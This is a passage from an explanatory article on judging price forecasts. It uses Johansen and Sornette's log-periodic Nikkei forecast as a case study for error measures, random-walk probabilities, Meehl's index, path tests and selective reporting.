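Johansen and Sornette wrote that the relative error of their curve had stayed within ±2% over ten years, including the year of the forecast. This is hard to reconcile with an index that stood 7.8% below the target on the anniversary and could jump 3.59% in a single day.

They almost certainly took the percentage of the logarithm of the index, since both their formula and their plot of the forecast use the log. The log of 20,500 is 9.93, and 2% of that is 0.199. An error of that size in the log means the index could be anywhere from about 16,800 to 25,000, or from 18% below the target to 22% above it.

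Even bad forecasts have small errors on this scale. The no-change forecast from the publication date, which missed a rise of a third, had an error of 2.9%. The error also depends on the unit. With the Nikkei in thousands of points, the log of the target would be 3.02 instead of 9.93, and the same gap of 0.199 would be an error of 6.6%. The difference between two logs avoids this problem because the unit cancels out. The claim of ±2% is correct on this scale, but most readers will take it to mean that the index stayed within a few hundred points of the curve.

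### When there are many forecasts

Averaging the ratios from a series of forecasts is unreliable because a single forecast of almost no change can produce an enormous ratio and distort the average. The standard solution is a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts the actual changes from the predicted ones. If the forecasts are the right size on average, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. A slope below 1 means the forecasts overstate the moves.

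Suppose a forecaster predicts log changes of +0.40, +0.20, −0.20 and −0.40 in four years, and the actual changes are +0.25, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.05. The forecaster got the direction right in three of the four years, but the slope of actual on predicted changes is only 0.35, so the predicted moves were nearly three times too large. The squared errors add up to 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the no-change forecast, so it would have been more accurate to assume that prices would stay the same.

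The forecasts still have some value. Multiplying each one by 0.35 reduces the sum of squared errors to 0.041, less than half that of the benchmark. But the 0.35 comes from the same four outcomes, so this is an in-sample result, and testing the correction would require further forecasts.

The regression should use price changes rather than price levels. Prices a year apart are usually similar, so regressing actual levels on predicted levels often gives a slope near 1 even when the forecasts are useless. If a forecaster publishes a one-year forecast every month for five years, the 60 forecasts overlap. Each shares eleven months of price changes with the next, so together they contain far less information than forecasts for 60 separate years would. The slope also doesn't measure timing within the year. Testing that requires looking at the whole path, including splitting the squared error into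 parts.

### How likely was the result by chance?

The amplitude test measures how close a forecast came, but not the probability that an unskilled forecast would have come as close. To calculate that probability, a judge needs a range of outcomes that count as success and the distribution of outcomes under the benchmark.

The benchmark for chance is a random walk with no drift and a volatility of 25%, starting at 14,208.8 on the publication date. Its log change over the year follows a normal distribution. The forecast counts as a success if the index ends within 5% of 20,500.

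1. Find the edges of the range. They are 19,475 and 21,525, which are log changes of 0.315 and 0.415 from the start.
2. Divide both by 0.25. The range then runs from 1.26 to 1.66 standard deviations above the centre.
3. Look up the area under the bell curve between those points. The curve has 10.36% of its area above 1.26 and 4.83% above 1.66, so the range contains about 5.5%.

A rise of any size has a 50% chance under the same assumptions. A forecast of the direction alone was therefore about nine times as likely to come true by chance as the forecast of a level. The next table shows the same calculation for wider margins and other assumptions.

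| Assumptions | Any rise | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, 25% volatility | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5.5% |
| 20% volatility | 50% | 23% | 9% | 3.9% |
| 30% volatility | 50% | 28% | 13% | 6.4% |
| Drift of −0.115 a year | 32% | 15% | 6% | 2.6% |
| Drift of +0.08 a year | 63% | 37% | 17% | 8.3% |
| Fat tails | 50% | 21% | 8% | 3.5% |

Each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others. The negative drift is the Nikkei's average since its peak, and the positive one is a plausible long-run figure for shares. The chance of a hit within 5% differs by a factor of three between these two drifts. A judge who believes the decline of the 1990s would have continued should therefore be much more impressed by the forecast than one who believes shares normally rise. Volatility matters less, at least between 20% and 30%.

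Allowing for fat tails makes a rise to 20,500 slightly harder to explain by luck, even though very large price changes are more common than a bell curve implies. The last row uses a standard fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same volatility. With it, the chance that the index halves in a year is about three times as high as under the bell curve, so a successful forecast of a crash would be easier to explain by luck. But because the volatility stays the same, the extra probability at the extremes comes from moves of moderate size, and the predicted rise was moderate, at about one and a half standard deviations. The effect of fat tails is probably weaker than the table suggests, because a yearly change is the sum of some 245 daily ones, and such sums tend to be closer to a bell curve than the daily changes are.

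The width of the margin has the largest effect. Widening it from 5% to 20% makes success by chance about five times as likely. Johansen and Sornette assumed in their forecast that the Nikkei would stay within the error bars of the fit. If those error bars are the ±2% of the logarithm, any level from 16,800 to 25,000 would have counted as a success, and the random walk had a 24% chance of ending in that range.

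Since the forecasters named no margin in advance, it makes sense to use the actual error as the margin and calculate the chance of coming at least that close. On 25 January 2000 the index was 7.8% below the target of 20,500. A random walk from the publication date had about a 9% chance of ending within 7.8% of the target. On 3 February the error was 3.5%, and the chance of coming at least that close was about 4%. If the random walk starts from the January low instead, the chance drops to 2.6%. The choice of dates alone can therefore lower the chance from about 9% to 2.6%.

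One in eleven is the fairest of these figures, and it is better than a coin toss but far from proof. Someone who expected the index to rise, and guessed the size of the rise from its usual swings, would occasionally do about as well. Calculating the probability that the physicists were merely lucky requires Bayes' theorem and an estimate of how plausible their model was beforehand, so 9% is not that probability.

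### Meehl's index

The chance calculation requires a full distribution of outcomes, but in 1990 the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a score that needs only a range. Meehl was worried about theories in psychology that predict only a direction, such as one group scoring higher than another. Almost everything in psychology correlates with almost everything else, so a bad theory has a good chance of getting the direction right.

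Meehl held that a theory earns credit by predicting facts that would be improbable without it. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, retells Meehl's example of a weather theory. Nobody will be impressed if the theory correctly predicts that it will rain sometime next April. People will be more interested if it correctly names the five days it will rain, and they will start to take it very seriously if it also correctly predicts how many millimetres will fall each day.

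The index multiplies the closeness of a prediction by its narrowness. Witte, Stanciu and Zenker (2022), in *Predicted as observed?*, give the formula as:

C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

Here I is the width of the interval that the theory allows, and D is the distance from the outcome to that interval, or zero if the outcome falls inside it. S, which Meehl called the *Spielraum* (German for "leeway"), is the width of the range in which the outcome could plausibly fall whether or not the theory is true.

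Reading notes on Meehl's paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), give the example of a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts that it will be positive, and another that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3. The measured value is 0.4, so strictly speaking the vague theory has succeeded and the precise one has failed. By Meehl's formula, the vague theory scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the precise one scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The index thus gives a higher score to a precise theory that narrowly misses than to a vague one that succeeds, as Meehl intended.

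For the Nikkei, a reasonable *Spielraum* is the range that contains 95% of outcomes under the no-change benchmark. With a volatility of 25%, it extends 0.49 in either direction from the publication-day price in log terms, from about 8,700 to 23,200, so S is 0.98. An interval of 5% on either side of 20,500 has a log width of 0.100. The close of 18,896 on the anniversary was 0.030 below its lower edge. The index is then:

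C = (1 − 0.030/0.98) × (1 − 0.100/0.98) = 0.969 × 0.898 = 0.87

This seemingly high score needs a comparison. A no-change forecast with the same 5% margin scores 0.68, though the Nikkei rose by a third. A forecast of a 20% fall with the same margin scores 0.48. Correctly forecasting that the index would rise, without giving an amount, scores 0.50. So a narrow forecast that got the direction wrong and missed by thousands of points scores almost as well as a correct forecast of the direction.

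Widening the margin of the physicists' forecast to 10% makes the anniversary close a hit but lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.80. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found the same imbalance in computer simulations, where the precision of a prediction influenced the index far more than its accuracy did. A forecaster who knows that a judge will use Meehl's index therefore has an incentive to give a single number with no margin. This is unfortunate, because an honest statement of uncertainty is one of the most useful parts of a forecast.

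### Who chooses the range?

One objection to the index is that the *Spielraum* is a matter of choice. Nalborczyk lists three sources for its limits: the definition of the scale, physical facts, and background knowledge. A questionnaire scored from 0 to 20 has a natural range, and so does human height. Share prices cannot fall below zero but have no ceiling, so the upper limit has to come from background knowledge, and people with different knowledge will set different limits.

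The next table gives the index for four forecasts with three ranges, using the anniversary close throughout. The second range covers the lowest and highest closes since the 1989 peak. The third runs from zero to the record high, and its scores use index points because zero has no logarithm.

| Range of possible values | 20,500 ±5% | 20,500 ±10% | No change ±5% | "It will rise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
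| 8,700 to 23,200 (95% under no change) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 12,880 to 38,916 (closes since the peak) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 38,916 (in points) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The physicists' forecast scores almost the same with the first two ranges, but the score has to be read differently. With the second range, predicting a rise earns almost no credit, because the index started near the bottom of the range and had little room to fall. With the third, nearly every narrow forecast scores well, and the lead over the no-change forecast shrinks from 0.19 to 0.06. A very wide range can make a forecast look accurate, so a score of 0.93 can't be interpreted without the range and the benchmark's score.

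Meehl knew the index was rough and called it tentative. The objection doesn't defeat it entirely, because every measure of surprise needs some view of what could have happened. The chance calculation has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose the drift and the volatility, but those choices are easier to check. Anyone with past prices can calculate the volatility, and the table of chances shows how much the answer changes if the estimate is wrong. The range for Meehl's index should also come from past prices, with the rule for setting it written down before the outcome is known.

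Witte and colleagues would object to using volatility at all. They agree with Meehl that a comparison between theory and observation should leave out the standard deviation. Their reason is that the standard deviation in an experiment depends on several things, including poor measurement and how the researchers chose their sample, so the same effect can look larger in a better-run laboratory. They propose a simpler measure, the predicted effect divided by the observed one, which is the inverse of the amplitude ratio. For the Nikkei from publication to the anniversary, it is 0.367 divided by 0.285, or 1.29.

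That argument applies well to psychology experiments but not to closing prices, because the Nikkei is measured with almost no error. Its volatility is a property of the market and determines how far the index could have moved by chance. A ratio of 1.29 would be equally good for a bond index that rarely moves 5% in a year, although chance would produce the two results with very different frequencies.

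Even with a sensible range, Meehl's index has a related flaw, because it treats every value in the range as equally likely. An interval of 5% around the no-change forecast is as narrow in log terms as one of 5% around 20,500, so both get 0.898 for narrowness. But the random walk had a 16% chance of ending in the first interval and a 5.5% chance of ending in the second. Meehl wanted to reward predictions that would be improbable without the theory, and for prices, calculating the chance under a random walk does this more directly. The physicists then get extra credit for predicting a large move, the riskiest part of their forecast.

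## Testing the shape and timing of the path

The amplitude test and the chance calculation each check a forecast on one date at a time, but a path forecast also makes predictions for all the dates in between. Most people check those dates by plotting the forecast and the actual prices on one chart, sometimes adding a correlation coefficient, but both methods can make a worthless forecast look good.

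### Nonsense correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated time series often have large correlations, and called this "nonsense correlation". In 2017 Ernst and colleagues calculated that, across many pairs of independent random walks, the correlation averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.49. A correlation of 0.5 between a forecast curve and a price is therefore ordinary even if the two are unrelated.

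More data does not help, because each shock in a random walk stays in every later value, and an extra year of prices mostly carries forward the movements of earlier years. With independent observations, the correlation between unrelated quantities would shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Two random walks that happen to drift upwards for a long time will correlate strongly, and the correlation will be strongly negative if they drift in opposite directions.

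More sophisticated measures have the same problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) examines distance correlation, which can detect any kind of relationship and runs from 0 to 1. In simulations of 2,000 pairs of independent walks with 5,000 steps each, the distance correlation averaged 0.50, and 82% of the pairs scored above 0.3. It averaged only 0.025 when Zhu and Xie applied it to the individual steps instead of the levels.

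Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, do little better. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) found standard deviations of 0.47 for Spearman's correlation and 0.33 for Kendall's, the two common versions. They also showed why the usual significance tests fail. With 2,000 observations, or about eight years of daily prices, any Spearman correlation beyond ±0.044 is significant at the 5% level under the standard test, so almost any two unrelated prices will appear to be significantly linked.

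A judge can test the shape and timing of a forecast curve by comparing changes instead of levels. If the curve implies a rise of 2% in March and a fall of 1% in April, the judge can compare those figures with the actual changes in those months. But monthly changes are noisy, and a curve can match them fairly well while slowly drifting away from the price. The judge should therefore also measure the error in the level, such as by the mean squared error, and compare it with the error of a simple benchmark.

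### Forecasts that repeat the last price

Many forecast charts join a series of short forecasts into one line. The forecaster predicts February from data up to January, then March from data up to February, and so on. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that such a line looks very accurate even when each prediction merely repeats the last price, which makes the line a copy of the price series shifted one step to the right. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the error is the vertical gap, which can be large wherever the price moves quickly.

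For example, the Nikkei ended March 2000 at about 20,340 and April at about 17,970. A forecaster who repeated the previous month's close each month would have predicted 20,340 for April and been 13% too high. On a chart of the whole year, though, these forecasts would seem to follow the index down, and their correlation with it is 0.84, even though every one of them predicted no change.

A no-change forecast made once, at the end of 1999, would be a horizontal line at 18,934, which was 37% too high by the end of 2000. If prices follow a true random walk, both charts show the best possible forecast. The horizontal line looks naive by comparison only because the other chart uses eleven more months of data. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend relying on error measures, and suggest plotting each forecast against its outcome as a point, which removes the time axis that creates the illusion.

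Johansen and Sornette's Nikkei chart avoids this flaw because they extended one curve from data that ended in 1998 and did not refit it during 1999. A reader who sees a close match on any other chart should check whether the forecaster refitted the curve to later data.

### Splitting the error into three parts

The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. It combines several kinds of mistake, which a simple identity separates:

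mean squared error = (m_f − m_a)² + (s_f − s_a)² + 2·s_f·s_a·(1 − r)

Here m_f and m_a are the averages of the forecast and actual values over the path, s_f and s_a are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. The divisor in the standard deviations is the number of dates, not one less. For prices, all values should be logs.

The first term is bias, which is large if the whole curve sits too high or too low. The second is amplitude, which is large if the curve swings too much or too little. The third mostly reflects timing, but it covers every fault in the pattern, including a wrong shape. It is zero only if forecast and outcome rise and fall together in exact proportion.

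The identity holds because the mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That variance is s_f² + s_a² − 2·r·s_f·s_a, which equals the sum of the second and third terms.

A late forecast can have a large error even when its shape and size are right. Suppose a price follows a sine wave between −1 and 1, and a forecaster predicts the same wave but late by an angle θ, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. Over a whole cycle, the bias and amplitude error are both zero, each standard deviation is the square root of one half, and the correlation is cos θ. The mean squared error is therefore 1 − cos θ. A delay of 60 degrees, or one-sixth of a cycle, gives an error of 0.5, the same as a flat line through the middle of the wave.

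| Delay | Correlation | Error of the late wave | Error of a flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/12 of a cycle | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 1/6 of a cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 of a cycle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 of a cycle | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the delay is more than a sixth of a cycle, the forecaster would have done better to predict no wave at all. For a wave that repeats every twelve months, a sixth of a cycle is only two months.

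A forecaster who expects to be late can reduce the error by predicting a smaller wave. With a delay of a sixth of a cycle, halving the wave's height lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.375, even though the amplitude is then wrong. A curve that is too flat may come from a forecaster who was sensibly unsure about the timing, so the amplitude term is not always a sign of a bad model.

### Measures that forgive a delay

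Some analysts find this treatment of late forecasts too harsh. Suppose a price is 100, 130, 100, 100 and 100 in five successive months, and a forecaster predicted 100, 100, 130, 100 and 100. The forecaster got the size of the spike right but placed it one month late. The squared errors add up to 1,800, because the forecast misses the real spike in the second month and predicts a false one in the third. A flat forecast of 100 misses only the real spike, so its squared errors add up to 900.

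Dynamic time warping compares series that run at different speeds. It matches each point of one series to one or more points of the other, keeping the points in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total gap. In the example, it pairs the predicted spike with the actual one and the remaining values of 100 with each other, so the distance is zero.

This method is sensible when the question is about shape. Speech recognition is a classic use, since a word is the same whether someone says it quickly or slowly. The method might also suit a researcher who wants to know whether bubbles rise and fall in a typical pattern.

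For most price forecasts, the date is part of the claim. The fund that bought put options on Japanese bonds in 1995 could have lost its whole stake if bond prices had fallen as forecast, but only after the options expired. Companies that buy wheat for a particular harvest, or borrow money until a particular month, can also lose money when a forecast is right about the price but wrong about the date.

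Warping can also stretch and squeeze any two curves until they look more alike, including a forecast and an unrelated random walk. A judge who uses it needs to warp the benchmark and a set of simulated random walks in the same way, and see how well those match the later data. The forecaster should state the largest allowed shift in advance, and the judge should report the shift that the method used, because a result such as "the right shape, three months late" is much more useful than a small distance alone.

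### Bands for a whole path

A single curve doesn't show how far the price can stray before the forecast has failed. Many forecasters add a band, which they usually calculate separately for each date. A 90% band then means that the price has a 90% chance of falling inside it on any given date. The chance that the price stays inside on every date is generally lower, though readers tend to assume that it is also 90%.

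If a price follows a random walk, it has a 90% chance of being inside each of twelve monthly bands, but only about a 64% chance of being inside all of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of being inside all twelve would be 0.9¹², or 28%. It is higher because the error after six months is the sum of six monthly surprises, and five of them are already in the error after five months. These two errors have a correlation of 0.91, so a price inside its band in May will probably still be inside in June.

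A joint prediction band has to be wider than separate 90% bands for each month. For a random walk over twelve months, making every monthly band 40% wider raises the joint probability to 90%. With a volatility of 25% and a start at 14,208.8, the Nikkei's level on the publication date, this widens the band for January 2000 from about 9,400–21,400 to about 8,000–25,300. If the correlations between months are unknown, a 99.2% band for each month still guarantees a joint probability of at least 90%. These bands are 60% wider than the separate 90% bands.

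Jordà and Marcellino (2007), in *Path Forecast Evaluation*, point out that even a band of the right width has the wrong shape for judging a path, because it ignores how the errors in different months are related. Suppose a price follows a random walk and ends the first month 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast and the second month 1.5 below it, using the standard deviation of the forecast error for each month. Both errors lie inside their 90% bands. But the price must fall by 3.6 monthly standard deviations in the second month, which has a chance of about one in 7,000 if monthly changes are normally distributed. The band accepts this path but rejects much more likely ones that drift slightly too far in one direction.

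The accurate region for two dates is an ellipse, but for twelve dates it is a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid, which is impossible to draw. Jordà and Marcellino therefore convert the errors along the path into independent shocks, one for each date, and sum their squares. They then use a method by the statistician Henry Scheffé to turn the result into bands that fit on an ordinary chart.

For a random walk, the independent shocks are the errors in the monthly changes. A judge can divide each one by the monthly volatility, square it, and add up the twelve results. The total averages 12 if the forecast path and the volatility are right, and exceeds 18.5 about 10% of the time. This test is good at detecting large monthly swings but poor at detecting a slow drift, because it squares each month's error separately and a drift adds little to any one of them. The Nikkei's rise of a third in the year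 after publication, if spread evenly over the months, would have added only 1.3 to the total for a no-change forecast.

### Tests that compare two sets of paths

The more useful question is usually whether one forecaster's paths are better than another's. The standard method is the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares them at one horizon at a time. For each forecast, the judge subtracts the second forecaster's squared error from the first's. The average of these differences, divided by its standard error, shows whether the second forecaster is reliably better at that horizon.

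Running the test separately for every horizon produces confusing results. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, compares two methods for forecasting the earnings of production workers 2 to 24 months ahead. One method seemed better at most of the 23 horizons, but only six of the differences were statistically significant, and the second method was slightly better at six other horizons. With that many comparisons, even a perfect model will probably look worse at a few horizons by chance.

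Quaedvlieg proposed two ways to judge all the horizons together. A forecaster has uniform superiority if its expected error is smaller than a rival's at every horizon. Average superiority requires only a smaller weighted average, so a good result at twelve months can make up for a bad one at three. The second standard is easier to meet, but somebody has to choose the weights. A company that buys wheat once a year might give nearly all the weight to one month.

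To test for uniform superiority, Quaedvlieg takes the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics, which comes from the horizon where the supposedly better forecaster does worst. If even that statistic exceeds a threshold, the forecaster is better at every horizon. Quaedvlieg obtained the threshold by resampling the data, but it can be far too low, and Monschang, Trede and Wilfling published a correction in January 2026.

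Suppose two forecasters are equally good at all of twelve horizons, and the results at different horizons are independent. The smallest of the twelve statistics is then nearly always negative, so the threshold has to be about −0.77 to give a false alarm only 5% of the time. Suppose instead that the first forecaster is much better at eleven horizons and exactly equal at the twelfth. Uniform superiority is false, since it requires an advantage at all twelve. But the smallest statistic now comes from the twelfth horizon alone, and it exceeds −0.77 about 78% of the time, giving a false alarm each time. Real horizons overlap, so the distortion is usually smaller. Requiring the smallest statistic to pass 1.645, the ordinary threshold for a single test, keeps false alarms at or below 5% in large samples, but it makes uniform superiority hard to establish.

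*Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy* (Martinez, 2019) uses a measure that accounts for how errors at different horizons move together, which neither of Quaedvlieg's tests does. For two horizons, such as one and two months ahead, let a and b be the mean squared errors at the first and second, and let c be the average product of the two errors. The score is ab − c², and lower is better. Suppose two forecasters both have a = 1 and b = 2. The first forecaster's errors carry over from one month to the next, so that c = 1 and the score is 1. The second forecaster's errors are unrelated, so that c = 0 and the score is 2. The first forecaster scores better because part of the second month's error carried over from the first, so less of it is new.

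This measure penalises a forecaster only lightly for being wrong by the same amount at every horizon. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score is 1. Adding a constant error of 3 at both horizons raises the mean squared errors, a and b, to 10, but it also raises c to 9, so the score is only 19. Errors of the same size that were unrelated to each other would score 100. Martinez found the same weakness in simulations, where the test was worse than its rivals at detecting bias but better at detecting differences in how errors develop along the path.

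This leniency can produce odd results. Martinez compared the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts from 1985 to 2000 with those of several economic models. One model had the least accurate forecasts of economic growth at every horizon, yet it was significantly better than the staff by the path measure. That might be useful for studying how shocks spread through the economy, but anyone who needed to know next year's growth would have been better off with the staff forecasts. A price curve that is 20% too high all year is a serious failure, so price forecasts should not be judged by this measure alone.

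All these tests require many paths from different forecast origins. The smallest sample in Martinez's simulations had 32. A single path is not enough to estimate the standard error in the Diebold–Mariano test, because the errors along one curve are not independent trials. Martinez's measure also fails with one path. In that case, a is the square of the first error, b is the square of the second, and c is their product, so ab − c² is always zero and every forecast gets a perfect score.

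Johansen and Sornette published only one curve for the Nikkei, so nobody can run these tests on it. Even a new curve every month would not quite have met the requirements, because Quaedvlieg and Martinez both require forecasters to estimate their models once or on a moving window of fixed length. The log-periodic curve always starts at the 1989 peak, so each new fit would have used more data than the last.

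### The Nikkei's path in 1999

A reader can still test whether the index followed the forecast path better than a simpler one. Johansen and Sornette wrote that the index had followed their curve "with rather impressive precision". Without a table of the curve's values, an exact check would require measuring the plot.

A useful benchmark for the curve is a straight line on a log scale, from the Nikkei's level on the publication date to the forecast of 20,500 a year later. The line has the same target as the curve, without a theory of how the index would reach it. The table compares the line with a no-change forecast on five dates for which newspapers reported the close. Each error is the log of the actual level minus the log of the forecast.

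| Date | Nikkei | Straight line | Error of the line | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 1999 | 13,921 | 14,732 | −0.057 | −0.020 |
| 6 May 1999 | 17,301 | 15,726 | +0.095 | +0.197 |
| 5 July 1999 | 18,135 | 16,702 | +0.082 | +0.244 |
| 30 December 1999 | 18,934 | 19,972 | −0.053 | +0.287 |
| 25 January 2000 | 18,896 | 20,500 | −0.081 | +0.285 |

The straight line's mean squared error is 0.0057, about a ninth of the figure for no change, and the line was never more than 10% from the index on these dates. Anyone who knew the target in January 1999 could have followed the index quite closely by drawing a straight line to it.

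In the error decomposition, bias contributes almost nothing and amplitude about 5%. The remaining 95% comes from the third term, mainly because the index made most of its rise in the spring, while the line spread the rise over the year. The correlation between the line and the index is 0.82, even though the line predicts the same change for every day and so gives no information about when the index would rise.

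The curve would need a smaller error than this line to show that its log-periodic shape improved the forecast. *Critical Market Crashes*, Sornette's 2003 review, describes the curve as turning upwards at the beginning of 1999 and downwards at the beginning of 2000. A smooth half-wave with its low point on the publication date and its peak at 20,500 a year later has a mean squared error of 0.0079 on the five dates, which is worse than the line. The actual curve may have had a different form and done better. Five unevenly spaced dates are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't support the idea that the shape mattered.

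The joint test gives a similar result. The five dates divide the year into five intervals, each with its own expected volatility. If yearly volatility was 25%, the sum of squared shocks is 3.4 for the straight line and 4.6 for no change. A forecast fails only if its sum exceeds 9.2, so the Nikkei's path in 1999 was compatible with both a steady climb to 20,500 and a random walk with no trend.

Johansen and Sornette judged their forecast by its relative error of ±2%, which is almost certainly 2% of the logarithm of the price, and so roughly 20% of the price itself. The straight line and the half-wave both stayed within that margin on all five dates.

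Even a constant forecast of 16,600 has a relative error of less than 2% at every year-end from 1992 to 1999, although not on every day in between. The curve did much better than a constant would have in the first two years, when the index fell by 41%, but it was fitted to data that included those years.

They also stressed that the error had not grown after the last fitted price. This is a better argument, because very flexible curves often move sharply away from actual prices as soon as the fitted data end, and theirs did not. But the test is easier to pass than it seems if errors of up to 20% were already normal during the fit.

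### What happened after January 2000

The verdict would have been very different if Johansen and Sornette had continued their plot of the outcome a few months past 28 January 2000. The next table compares the index with the target of 20,500 as if that level would last, which they had not promised.

| Date in 2000 | Nikkei | Distance from 20,500 | Error as a share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
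| 28 January | 19,435 | −5% | 0.5% |
| End of March | 20,340 | −1% | 0.1% |
| End of April | 17,970 | −12% | 1.3% |
| End of May | 16,330 | −20% | 2.3% |
| End of December | 13,786 | −33% | 4.0% |

At the end of March the forecast looked nearly perfect, only two months late. A month later the index had fallen by 11.6%. By the end of the year it was slightly below its level at the end of 1998, having lost all its gains since the last fitted price.

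In the original preprint, Johansen and Sornette wrote that their formula provided a prediction for the "general trend of 1999 and 2000". By that description, the right time for a full evaluation was the end of 2000, although a forecaster can fairly reply that the target was only for January 2000.

Sornette's review, *Critical Market Crashes*, extended the comparison with a plot that ran to February 2001, and counted the downturn as a second success. According to the review, the curve had a maximum at the beginning of 2000 that closely matched the index's actual maximum. If the curve in the preprint had a clear peak there, this counts in its favour, because few people forecast both a rise and the fall after it. But the text of the preprint did not mention a coming peak. Neither did the evaluation of February 2000, which discussed only the upturn and appeared about two months before the index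 began to fall.

The published parameters also make the two turning points hard to reconcile. They determine how fast the wave moves, even without the unpublished values for its height and starting position. A wave rises from a trough to the next peak as its angle advances by π, or about 3.14 radians. With the published parameters, the angle advances by only 1.7 radians in 1999, so the full rise takes almost two years.

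If the trough came at the start of 1999, the next peak was due in November 2000, when the index had already been falling for months. If the peak came in early 2000, the trough was due in April 1998, about nine months before the upturn the authors said they had predicted. A wave becomes a worse forecast than a flat line when its timing is off by more than a sixth of a cycle. A full cycle lasts about 3.7 years at this stage, so that limit is a little over seven months, and either turning point would miss by more. The printed values may contain a mistake, or the authors may have drawn the curve with different values. A table of the curve's monthly levels would resolve this.

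The index also fell faster than the printed values imply. With those values and a peak in early 2000, the wave would have been a little less than halfway down by the end of the year, but the index had by then lost all it had gained since the end of 1998. Sornette's review gives no separate error for 2000. It repeats the wording of the evaluation three years earlier, that the relative error was within ±2% "over a time period of 10 years", although the review's plot covers eleven.

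Johansen and Sornette warned in February 2000 that the index would "break away" from the curve at some point, even if the underlying model remained valid. Their formula is an approximation that gets worse with time, and they expected to need another term eventually. This limitation is reasonable, but they did not say when the curve would stop being reliable. Without such a date, a bad match in late 2000 need not count against the model, even though a good match in 1999 counts for it. The forecaster can prevent this by ending the published curve on the last day it is meant to hold, so that the judge can measure the error on every date up to then.

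## Counting the forecasts that were not reported

A random walk had about a 9% chance of ending as close to 20,500 as the Nikkei did a year after Johansen and Sornette published their forecast. That figure applies if they made only one forecast. If they had made eight forecasts for unrelated markets, each with the same chance of coming that close by luck, at least one would have done so 53% of the time.

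Selective reporting means publicising forecasts that came true and leaving out those that did not. It doesn't require false statements, and it often happens without bad intentions, because few people ask about forecasts that failed.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

If each forecast has a 5% chance of a hit, the chance that 14 independent forecasts all miss is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The chance of at least one hit is therefore 51% with 14 forecasts and 90% with 45.

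Attempts are often not independent, however. Fourteen copies of the same forecast have no better chance of a hit than one. If someone instead makes 14 forecasts of one price for one date, each with a 5% chance, and their ranges don't overlap, the chance of a hit is 14 times 5%, or 70%. Multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of each always gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one hit.

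An old swindle works the same way as sealing 1,024 files and opening only one. The swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share index will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to the 512 who got the correct tip, and again splits them in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct tips in a row, which an honest guesser would manage once in 1,024 tries. The swindler has sent 2,046 tips, of which 1,023 were wrong.

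The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 newsletter writers each make a weekly forecast by tossing a coin, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will be right every week for the first ten weeks. That writer may sincerely believe in the method, and will probably be the one journalists call.

### Where attempts hide

Sornette's later forecasts for American shares show how attempts can accumulate even when nobody conceals them. In *When Stock Market Models Crash*, LeCompte traces them from August 2002, when Sornette used log-periodic curves to forecast the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. He predicted that the index would reach about 1,000 in the first half of 2003, fall below 700 by mid-2004 and recover to about 800 a year later. It did reach about 1,000 in June 2003, but it was above 1,100 in mid-2004, about 60% higher than predicted, and at about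 1,200 in mid-2005, about 50% higher.

Someone who stopped checking in June 2003 would have judged the forecast correct. Over three years, Sornette refitted the curve many times, used three versions of the formula, and analysed foreign markets, a broader American index, and the S&P 500 in foreign currencies and gold. In 2005 he plotted 20 "equiprobable scenarios" in which the market rose moderately, stayed flat or fell. With so many curves, one will probably resemble the eventual price. He did post them openly, and he acknowledged in December 2004 that the predictions for the US market "have not been verified".

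These forecasts did not exist in February 2000, so Johansen and Sornette could not have included them in their evaluation. But anyone who cites the Nikkei success today as evidence for the method should count them, along with the Japanese bond forecast of 1995 and the winning bet of October 1997.

| Where attempts hide | How a false success arises | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Other assets | Someone runs one formula on many markets and publicises the best result | Earlier and later papers by the same authors, and their websites |
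| Other horizons | A curve fits in June but not in December | The original chart, extended with later prices |
| Other versions of the model | A researcher fits several formulas and shows one | Older versions of the preprint, appendices and published code |
| Other forecasters | A newspaper interviews the one who was right | Surveys from before the outcome and back issues of newsletters |
| Dropped forecasts | A forecaster deletes a page or stops mentioning it | Web archives and newspaper databases |

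Preprint servers usually keep every version of a paper, so a changed target is easy to spot. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has dated copies of many pages that their owners later edited or deleted. Newsletters are harder to check because publishers often show back issues only to subscribers. Searching for the forecaster's name, with results limited to dates before the outcome, works best because a search for "predicted the crash" will mostly find people who were right or who say they were.

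No search will find a forecast that someone made privately and never mentioned. The bond forecast stayed private until Laloux and colleagues wrote about it three years later.

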